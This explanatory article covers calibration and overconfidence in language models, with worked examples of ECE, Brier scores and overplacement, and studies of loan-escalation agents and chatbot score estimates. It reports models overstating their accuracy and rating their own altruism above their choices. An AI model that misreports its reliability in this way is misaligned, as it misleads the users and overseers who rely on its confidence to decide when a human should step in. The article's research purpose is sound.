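# How language models rate their own judgment against human judgment

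## What does it mean for a model to overrate its own judgment?

How far people can rely on a language model depends partly on how well it judges its own work. A model's self-rating is its estimate of how good its own answer, decision or other work is, which it may state in words or show by what it does. A model overrates its judgment when it overestimates either how well it does or how well it compares with people.

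In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave language models loan applications from the records of LendingClub, an American lender. An applicant might want $12,000 to consolidate debts, have had a job for five years, spend 14.3% of income on debt and have a credit score of 712. The model first predicts whether the lender approved the loan. It then sees its prediction and chooses between acting on it and passing the case to a person, which is called escalation. Whether it should escalate depends on its chance of being right and on the escalation threshold, the estimated chance below which it hands the case over. If it estimates its chance at 85% when the true figure is 65%, it may well decide a case that a person should have seen.

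A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to an input. Developers can make it the core of an agent by letting it act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through tasks of several steps and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. After the initial training and before release, developers refine the model's behaviour through post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to post-training, which may also affect how a model rates its own judgment. One common method rewards the answers that people prefer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues,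 2026) points out that if people prefer assured answers, this training may teach a model to report more confidence than it should.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being right, and its accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking a confidence of 80% requires many answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 80%, of which 80 should be correct. A model is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every level of confidence.

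An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older image classifier with a newer one that was much deeper and more accurate. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer network's average confidence was well above its own accuracy.

The simplest measure of the error is overconfidence: mean confidence minus accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models that were on average 88% confident and 79% right, which makes them overconfident by 9 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. The trouble with a difference of averages is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Here are ten made-up answers from one model:

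| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −20 points |
| All (mean 75%) | 10 | 7 | 70% | +5 points |

A model that is overconfident by only 5 points on average can still be far too confident in half its answers and not confident enough in the other half. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found this pattern in GPT-5-mini. Its estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but its errors in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

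Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For the ten answers this gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 points, where zero is perfect calibration. Because ECE drops the sign, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Michael and colleagues report both measures.

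ECE also has weaknesses. It depends on the choice of bins. If one bin from 50% to 100% held all ten answers, the ECE would fall from 25 points to 5 without any change in the model. ECE can also be perfect for a model with very little knowledge. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong, and an agent would need that information to escalate the right cases.

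The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, without bins. In the form now common for yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower is better, and the ten answers in the table average 0.265. The model would have scored better, at 0.21, if it had given every answer 70% confidence.

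The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying "30% chance of rain" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster could to some extent tell wet periods from dry ones. Overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. On the 0-to-1 scale, a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

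### Three kinds of overconfidence

These measures all compare a model only with the truth. In ordinary speech, "overconfident" often means that someone rates themselves too highly compared with other people, and psychologists long used the word for both kinds of error. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in the research and showed that they don't always occur together.

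Overestimation means expecting a better result than one gets, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement means rating oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is exact. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The ranges contain it less than half the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make this error too. Their ranges should have contained the true answer 99% of the time but did so 65% of the time.

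Researchers usually ask, "How sure are you that this answer is right?" The responses can't be used to separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates their chance of being right. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask for an estimated score on a whole test, and then how certain the respondent is of that estimate. For example, a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed is too certain, but she underestimates herself. Michael and colleagues note that this limitation applies to their own results, since they asked models about single answers.

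Overplacement needs four numbers:

overplacement = (own expected score − others' expected score) − (own actual score − others' actual score)

Overplacement subtracts a model's actual lead over people from its predicted lead, because a model that predicts it will do better than people is right if it does. Suppose a model predicts that it will get 15 questions right on a test and gets 12. It predicts that people will get 14, and they get 10. The model overestimates its own score by 3. Its predicted lead is 1 and its actual lead is 2, so its overplacement is 1 − 2 = −1. The negative result means that the model underplaces itself relative to people, even though it overestimates its own score.

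The same formula can be rearranged as the model's error about itself minus its error about others. Here that is 3 − 4, or −1, because the model overrates both itself and people, but people slightly more. Papers differ in the order of subtraction, which matters when comparing their scores. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) takes the error about others first, so a positive score in its charts means that the model rates itself too low relative to others.

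### Why hard tasks produce overconfidence

Moore and Healy noticed that people most overestimate their own performance on the same tasks where they most underrate themselves relative to others. These are hard tasks, such as riding a unicycle or answering obscure trivia. On easy tasks, such as driving for an experienced driver, people underestimate their performance but rank themselves too high relative to others. Moore and Healy explain this pattern by incomplete information, without assuming vanity or modesty.

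Suppose someone is about to take a ten-question quiz and expects a score of about 5, for herself and for everyone else. Her actual score will depend on how easy the quiz is for everybody, and on her own skill or luck. Afterwards she has a gut feeling about her score, right on average but imprecise. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between that feeling and what she expected beforehand:

own expected score = *a* × prior expectation + (1 − *a*) × gut feeling

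others' expected score = *b* × prior expectation + (1 − *b*) × gut feeling

The weights depend on three variances. Let *S* be the variance in how easy quizzes are, *L* the variance in personal skill and luck, and *E* the variance of the error in the gut feeling. Then *a* = *E* ÷ (*S* + *L* + *E*), and *b* = (*L* + *E*) ÷ (*S* + *L* + *E*). The weight *b* is larger because her feeling partly reflects her own skill and luck, which tell her nothing about anyone else. So she pulls her estimate of herself towards the middle, and her estimate of others further. Moore and Healy print the larger weight for one's own score as well, but that must be a slip, because they write that the error vanishes when the gut feeling is exact, which happens only with the smaller weight.

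With *S* = 5, *L* = 3 and *E* = 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.5. On a hard quiz where she and everyone else typically score 1, she expects 1.8 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her own score by 0.8 and underplaces herself by 1.2. On an easy quiz where everyone typically scores 9, she expects 8.2 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her own score by 0.8 and overplaces herself by 1.2. Overestimation on hard tasks together with underestimation on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. In general, the average overestimation equals *a* times the amount by which the result falls short of the prior expectation, so it is positive when a task is harder than expected and negative when it is easier.

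Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, they estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The experimenters paid them for accurate estimates.

| Quiz | Mean score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
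| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The students' errors went in the predicted directions. They were smaller on easy quizzes, probably because people know when they have answered an easy question correctly. The estimates also reflect the predicted mechanism. In a statistical model of them, prior expectations had a weight of 0.28 when students judged the other participant and only 0.08 when they judged themselves. The errors did not shrink steadily with practice over the 18 rounds.

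The theory explains little about overprecision, which the students showed at every level of difficulty. Ranges they thought were 90.5% likely to contain a score contained it 73.1% of the time. The theory also doesn't cover wishful thinking or personality differences, and Moore and Healy call their data illustrative.

The hard-easy effect can carry over to language models because it requires only that confidence change less than accuracy as tasks get harder, a pattern Michael and colleagues found in their 11 models. The prediction about placement is less secure, because it assumes that one knows more about oneself than about others. That is plausible for a student leaving an exam, but less obvious for a model that has learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, and perhaps from little about its own record. If a model's estimate of itself were less precise than its estimate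 of people, the weights would be reversed and hard tasks would produce overplacement. A quiz can also be hard for people and easy for a model, in which case the two don't share a common difficulty. The formula for overplacement still works in all these cases, but whether a model places itself too high or too low has to be measured.

### Overconfident and still better

Suppose the agent at the loan desk is 90% confident on average and right 80% of the time, while the loan officer who takes over its escalated cases is right 70% of the time. The agent is overconfident by 10 points, but it is still more accurate than the officer, so escalating every case would lower accuracy from 80% to 70%.

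An agent can also be well calibrated about itself and still overrate its judgment relative to a human's. Suppose it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so on average it makes no error about itself. If it believes the officer is right only half the time, when the true figure is 85%, it thinks it is 10 points more accurate than the officer when it is 25 points less accurate. It therefore overplaces itself by 35 points. Improving its calibration would not correct this, because the error is in its estimate of the officer's accuracy.

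Absolute and relative errors therefore need separate treatment. Absolute errors affect whether people can treat a stated 80% confidence as an 80% chance of being right, for instance when setting an escalation threshold. Relative errors matter when choosing who should decide a case, and they need to be assessed case by case because an agent that is better on average may still be worse on unusual applications.

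Measuring whether a model overrates its judgment relative to a human's also requires a standard of correctness that is independent of both. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, the correct answer is whatever the human decision-makers chose, so the humans can't be wrong. That suits an agent whose job is to act as those people would have, but it can't show whether an agent judges loans better than they do. Showing that would require data on whether borrowers repaid, which a lender only has for the loans it granted.

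## How can a model's rating of itself against people be measured?

To measure overplacement, researchers compare the lead a model expects to have over people with its actual lead. They can measure the actual lead with a test that has known answers, but they have to infer the expected lead from what the model writes or does. They can ask it for predicted scores or trust ratings, offer it a bet or a choice of whom to delegate to, show it the same answer under different authors' names, or observe when it acts without asking anyone. Things other than a high self-rating can also affect the model's words and choices.

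### Asking for scores and trust ratings

The most direct method is to ask the model how many questions it will get right and how many a person will. Both predictions are in the same unit as the real scores, so they can go directly into the formula for overplacement, as in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The question must specify which people. A model that predicts it will beat "a human" at medical questions may be right about the average adult and wrong about doctors. The model may also have read the published human score for a well-known test, in which case its prediction reflects memory. Researchers should publish both predictions and not just the difference, because a large predicted lead can come from a low prediction for people as well as from a high one for the model.

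Some judgments, such as advice on whether to leave a job, have no score to predict. A researcher can still ask the model to rate its trust in its own judgment and in a person's, for example from 1 to 7. These ratings measure stated trust, and there is no true value to compare them with, so nobody can show that a 6 is too high. A model may also rate itself high because it tends to agree with flattering statements, or low because its training rewarded modest language.

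A model's stated rating can differ considerably from its behaviour. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism. Each model also answered 17 dilemmas three times, choosing between a selfish and a generous option, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The average self-rating was 77.5% on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the models chose the generous option only 65.6% of the time. Eighteen models rated themselves more than 5 points above their behaviour, and one rated itself more than 5 points below. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing the generous option 56% of the time.

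The average gap of 12 points isn't a clean measure of overestimation because it compares how strongly models agreed with some statements to a share of their choices, and a rating of 5.65 out of 7 need not correspond to 77.5% generous choices. The dilemmas also asked the models to advise a friend, so they measured what a model recommends to others. Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of the two scales. If the ratings were informative, models with higher ratings should have chosen generously more often. The correlation between ratings and generous choices was 0.36, which can't be distinguished from zero with only 24 models.

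It is better to have each model predict its own behaviour in the situations the test covers, as Andric recommends. The choice of options still matters. In a pilot study that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

### Making the model choose

Researchers can measure revealed trust, meaning whom the model relies on when it has to choose, by having it place bets or decide whom to delegate to. Suppose a right diagnosis earns 10 points, whoever makes it, and consulting a doctor loses 1 point. A model that maximizes its expected points should consult the doctor if it estimates that the doctor's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher than its own. A researcher can find out how large the model estimates this gap to be by raising the deduction until the model stops consulting the doctor. Games can provide similar evidence, since a model should choose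 different moves if it expects little skill from its human opponents.

The points may not determine the model's choice, though. It may keep the case because the prompt describes it as the decision-maker, or pass it on because its developers trained it to refer medical questions to doctors. Researchers can check for this by replacing the doctor with a source of known accuracy. If a model estimates its own accuracy at 80% and still hands cases to a source that is right 60% of the time, it is probably delegating out of habit.

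Researchers can also infer the self-rating from an agent's ordinary work by recording when it acts and when it escalates. The agent doesn't have to describe itself, so it has less occasion to sound modest or confident. But its behaviour depends on its escalation threshold as well as its confidence. An agent with 85% confidence and a threshold of 80% will act, and so will an agent with 65% confidence and a threshold of 60%. To separate confidence from threshold, a researcher has to ask for the confidence as well, or set the threshold by stating the penalties. If a mistake loses 4 points and an escalation always loses 1, an agent should act only when it thinks its chance of error is below 25%.

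### Showing the same answer under different names

A more controlled method is to show the model the same answer in separate runs, attributed to the model in one and to someone else in the other, and ask for its confidence each time. A higher rating under the model's own name can't come from a better answer, but it could come from either ownership bias or distrust of the other author. Adding a version with no name, and others with several different authors, helps distinguish these explanations. A model's own answers normally appear in its part of a conversation and a user's answers in the user's part, so if the answer's position changes along with the name, either change could cause the difference in ratings.

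Authorship and content also have to vary separately. Here are made-up confidence ratings for answers by a model and a doctor, each under both names:

| Who wrote the answer | Shown as the model's | Shown as the doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 70% |
| Doctor | 74% | 64% |

A researcher who compared only the model's answers under its own name with the doctor's answers under the doctor's name would find a gap of 16 points. The full table shows that 10 of those points come from the name and 6 from the content. The 6 points could be justified if the model's answers are right more often than the doctor's.

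They could also come from a preference for answers that the model would have given itself. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gave five small open models wrong answers to rate without naming an author. The models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. So removing the names doesn't make the comparison neutral. A researcher also has to compare answers that are right equally often.

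### What a sound test needs

The people and the model should answer the same items, with the same information and tools. A published human average may come from easier questions or from people who had less time, and it can't show which items people answered better than the model. The standard of correctness also has to be independent of both the people and the model.

Options should be shown in random order because a model may favour whichever comes first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Swapping the proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its choice by up to 25 points. Questions about the model and about people should also be asked in random order, since the first rating can serve as a reference point for the second.

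Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each of 116 physics questions. It was right in 79% of its attempts, but it answered 91% of the questions correctly at least once. A single run could not have shown how much its success on a given question varied.

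Repetition doesn't replace a large number of questions, however. With 300 questions and accuracy near 75%, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two independent scores is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

If a model scores 77% and people score 72%, the model's lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance. An apparent overplacement of 5 points could be too, because overplacement is calculated from the actual lead. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Giving both sides the same questions also reduces it, because some questions are hard for everyone. If one side is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the margin falls to about 5 points. These margins account only for the choice of questions. A different group of people might also have scored differently, so the study needs enough human participants.

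### When experts supply the right answers

For many important judgments, expert opinion is the only available standard, so the experts a model is compared with also determine the right answers. In TASTE, for example, ten safety researchers used a scale of 1 to 5 to score 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least 2 points apart, and they treated that researcher's preference as the right answer.

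Baig and colleagues estimated how well another expert would do by using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first expert. These scores matched the right answers 77% of the time. They matched 83% of the time for pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were just 50 such pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, a single score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the models Baig and colleagues tested can't be distinguished from guessing. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the experts is larger than the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores, which is about 13 points. The true margin is probably wider,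 because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

A model that expected to match these researchers' preferences as often as their colleagues do would be overplacing itself, but it would not necessarily be worse at judging research. In recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of disagreements. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. If a model had better expectations than the researchers, it would still lose marks each time it disagreed with them.

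Some of the models' failures look like real mistakes. Their choices depended on the order of the proposals, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had the same question.

A test with definite answers can avoid relying on opinion, but somebody still has to work those answers out. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had solved them. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions did not specify a convention and adjusted the marking to accept the conventions the agents had used.

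If the marking had accepted only one convention, a model that confidently used another acceptable one would have looked overconfident. The specialists who supplied the answers would score 100% by definition, so a fair human score would have to come from other specialists solving the problems from scratch. Each field would need its own specialist, since Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

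Marking errors can be large enough to change the conclusion about a model's self-rating. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In three tests based on public sources, the cause was an error in the question, the answer key or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and an error by the model in only four. One program gave no credit for *P* ÷ (3√6) because the key contained √6*P* ÷ 18, which is the same quantity.

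On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after the corrections. If its average confidence had been 85%, it would have looked overconfident by 38 points before the corrections and by 6 points after them. The corrected score may be somewhat too favourable, because the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed. They would not have caught a wrong answer that matched an error in the answer key. They also dropped flawed questions, so the two scores come from different sets of questions. A more balanced audit would also review a random sample of answers marked right, from people as well as models, without telling the reviewers who gave each answer.

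### How the way of asking changes the result

Even with a reliable standard, the measured confidence depends on the method. A researcher can ask the model for a number or read off the probability it gives to the words of its answer. This probability is called token confidence, after the tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model produces. Kim and Kang tested how much token confidence depends on the prompt. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token confidence.

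Average token confidence was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally asked for the model's best guess and its probability. Kim and Kang tested five models on four sets of questions. With the bare question, average token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers therefore looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt.

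The prompt also changed how well token confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so which of the two looks like the better signal depends on the prompt used to measure token confidence.

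A model's stated confidence can depend on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers for the models to rate, replacing one accepted form of an answer with another raised confidence by 11 points on average, while correct answers got only about 6 points more than plausible wrong ones. This is a particular problem for comparisons with people, because a person's answer will often be worded differently from the model's, and the model may give it lower confidence for that reason. The main experiments used small models that gave short answers without reasoning first. The shift in token confidence also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Kim and Kang did not test the leading commercial models.

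Some newer models seem less sensitive to the format of the question, at least in judgments about the world. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared asking for one number with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of 45 preplanned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction, and only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth attention. In a later experiment on calculating probabilities, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points. The request itself had altered the estimates, since using the weights to average estimates the model had already given changed the error by only 0.05 points.

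Researchers can also ask models to rate things other than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, do 38 kinds of task. The models then gave ratings from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals. For most models, effort or ability ratings predicted failure better than confidence ratings did, with higher effort indicating a greater risk of failure. Effort ratings were most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings were most useful on recall tasks.

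On the harder tasks, each model's best rating had a higher AUROC than its confidence rating, by an average of 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that adding effort to confidence improved a statistical prediction of failure, so the effort rating contains information that confidence lacks. However, a plain average of all seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone.

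The prompt did not define effort or ability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings as signals that may predict errors and do not assume that a model has observed its own effort. None of the seven ratings compares the model with a person. Ability would be the easiest to adapt for this, because a researcher can ask about a doctor's ability and the model's in the same words. Asking both questions in several wordings would show whether a small difference between the two ratings depends on the phrasing.

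## Are models more overconfident than people on the same questions?

Some language models have overestimated their accuracy far more than people did on the same questions, while others have done as well as people or better. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on yes-or-no questions generated by a program, so that the questions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The program combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, using rules of logic. For example, it derived "A is located in C" from "A is located in B" and "B is located in C". GPT-4o then turned each result into a question beginning "Is it true that". The five models tested had to answer, explain their reasoning and state the probability that they were right.

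Sun and colleagues built 10,000 questions, checked 2,000 of them by hand for ambiguity, and gave each person ten of the checked questions. A bonus gave the 545 people in the main analysis good reason to report their confidence honestly. For a randomly chosen question, a computer drew a lottery with random odds. If those odds were better than the person's stated confidence, the lottery decided the bonus. Otherwise, the person won the bonus if their answer was correct. People who overstated their confidence could therefore miss lotteries that offered a better chance of winning than their answer did.

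| | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Overconfidence on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | not tested |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points | 22 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62% | 85% | 24 points | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 62% | 95% | 33 points | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points | 59 points |

The models were overconfident by roughly 20 to 60 points on the full set of questions. For o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the gap shrinks to 15 points on the questions that people also answered, so some of its apparent errors on the full set may be due to flaws in the unchecked questions. GPT-3.5, at the top of the range, was right 35% of the time on questions where guessing would be right half the time, so something about the questions probably misled it systematically.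 The other three models, which were overconfident by 24 to 33 points, are better evidence because they were about as accurate as people.

### Where the gap opens

People were overconfident when they felt certain. According to lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the answers, people who stated 100% confidence were right 81% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and 92% for o1. At lower confidence, GPT-4o and o1 were more overconfident than people. For every 10-point drop in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and 26 for these two models, so at 90% confidence people were right about 76% of the time, o1 66% and GPT-4o 58%. People who said their answer was a coin toss were slightly underconfident, as they were right 54% of the time. Unlike the other models, Llama 3.2 was about equally accurate whatever confidence it stated.

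Sun and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. They suggest that a model cannot detect what its training data left out. A less dramatic explanation is that the models kept their stated confidence within a narrow range near the top of the scale. A steep slope means that a small drop in stated confidence is a strong warning that the answer may be wrong. Stated confidence explained 8% to 9% of the variation in whether o1 and GPT-4o were right, compared with 5% for people. A user who knew the slope could read GPT-4o's "90%" as slightly better than a 50% chance of being right, but most users don't know it and would take the number literally.

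The models' confidence estimates also seem not to account for the ways an answer can fail. Sun and colleagues asked the models separately how likely it was that their facts were right and that their reasoning was right. Multiplying the two probabilities gave a lower figure than the models' direct estimate, and using this figure instead reduced overconfidence by 5 to 9 points.

A second experiment tested whether the models' overconfidence spreads to people. Participants answered ten questions and could then revise each answer. One group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, a second group saw the model's confidence as well, and a control group saw nothing new. Compared with the control group, seeing only the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2 points. Seeing both the answer and the confidence raised them by 7.1 and 7.6 points. The difference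 in accuracy between the two groups that saw model answers could be due to chance, but the difference in overconfidence is unlikely to be.

Most of the increase in people's overconfidence came from answers the models were less confident in. When a model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer raised people's overconfidence by 13 points without making them more accurate. When people also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 16 points. This makes sense because the models used a narrow range of confidence levels. About half of the answers they gave with 90% confidence or less were right, but "85%" doesn't sound like a warning. Answers with more than 90% confidence raised people's accuracy by 10 points and left their overconfidence almost unchanged if they saw only the answer.

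### Estimates before and after a task

All of these ratings concern single answers. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) also asked for estimates of a total score. They ran five studies between late 2023 and early 2025 with the free versions of popular chatbots.

The chatbots did well in the first two studies, which were about forecasts. People predicted 60.6% of American football results correctly and expected 58.7%. ChatGPT was right 66.4% of the time and expected 67.1%, while Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, was right 56.7% of the time and expected 65.7%. Across nine Oscar categories, people picked an average of 3.65 winners and expected 4.29, ChatGPT picked 5.20 and expected 5.83, and Gemini picked 6.13 and expected 6.13. Each chatbot made only nine or ten sets of football forecasts and 15 sets of Oscar forecasts, so their averages are rough.

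In the other three studies, respondents estimated their score twice, once after a short practice round that included the correct answers and again after the main round. The tasks were guessing what 20 quick sketches depicted, answering 22 trivia questions, and answering 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had better grades than another. The table shows by how many questions, on average, respondents overestimated their score before and after each task. Claude Sonnet is a larger model than Claude Haiku.

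| | Drawings (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University life (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.7, then +0.5 | −0.4, then −1.8 | +2.5, then +1.3 |
| ChatGPT | +0.7, then +3.6 | +3.3, then +3.4 | +6.4, then +6.6 |
| Gemini | +9.1, then +13.5 | +4.9, then +6.7 | +1.1, then +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −2.1, then −1.1 | −0.3, then +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | +1.6, then +0.5 | +3.9, then +3.4 |

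The second number in each pair, the estimate made after the task, matters more. Before the task, a respondent has to guess how hard the questions will be, and even a sensible guess can be badly wrong. Afterwards, the respondent has seen and attempted every question. In Moore and Healy's theory, this gives the respondent a gut feeling about how it went, which should improve the estimate. If the estimate gets worse instead, the respondent learned nothing useful from the attempt about how it went. An agent also needs the later estimate when it has finished a piece of work and must decide whether a person should check it.

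Gemini's results in the drawing game are the most extreme case of overconfidence. It recognised 0.93 of the 20 sketches on average, and none in 11 of its 30 runs. It had predicted 10.03, despite having just seen the answers to five practice sketches, and after the game it estimated that it had recognised 14.40. It could still tell its better guesses from its worse ones to some extent. A correct guess had a 74% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one, not far below the 79% for people, although Gemini made so few correct guesses that its figure is imprecise.

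ChatGPT and Gemini did not become more accurate about their scores by doing any of the three tasks. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That is true of the drawing game, but in the trivia quiz both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately afterwards and people did not. People came to believe that they had got 9.69 of 22 questions right, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing. On university life, people's estimates improved by an amount that could be chance, and Haiku's improved slightly too.

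Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of answering, such as how easily a word came to mind, and that a chatbot has no such experience. Claude's results show that a model can sometimes improve its estimate anyway. People's feelings were also a poor guide on the trivia questions, where they were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet all did better than chance at telling the two apart.

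### Setting the difficulty exactly

Because of the hard-easy effect, a model can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one without any change in its ability to assess its own answers. Michael and colleagues found that their 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Measuring the hard-easy effect requires questions that differ only in difficulty, so they created LifeEval, a test made of such questions.

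A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model then states how likely it is that its guess lies within a certain number of years of the truth: 1, 5, 10 or 20. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the chance that a man or woman of each age dies before the next birthday. From these, Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance that a guess would succeed:

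chance of success = sum, over every age within the allowed distance of the guess, of (chance of surviving to that age) × (chance of dying at that age)

Suppose a woman of 90 has a 16% chance of dying at that age and, if she survives, an 18% chance at 91 and then a 20% chance at 92 (these rates are made up). A model guesses that she will die at 91, and the guess counts as correct if it is within one year. The chances of death at the three ages are 0.16, 0.84 × 0.18 and 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, which add up to about 45%, so a model that states 45% is exactly right about its own chances. An ordinary test would need many similar answers to establish this. The tables also show the best possible guess, and its chance of success defines how easy the question is.

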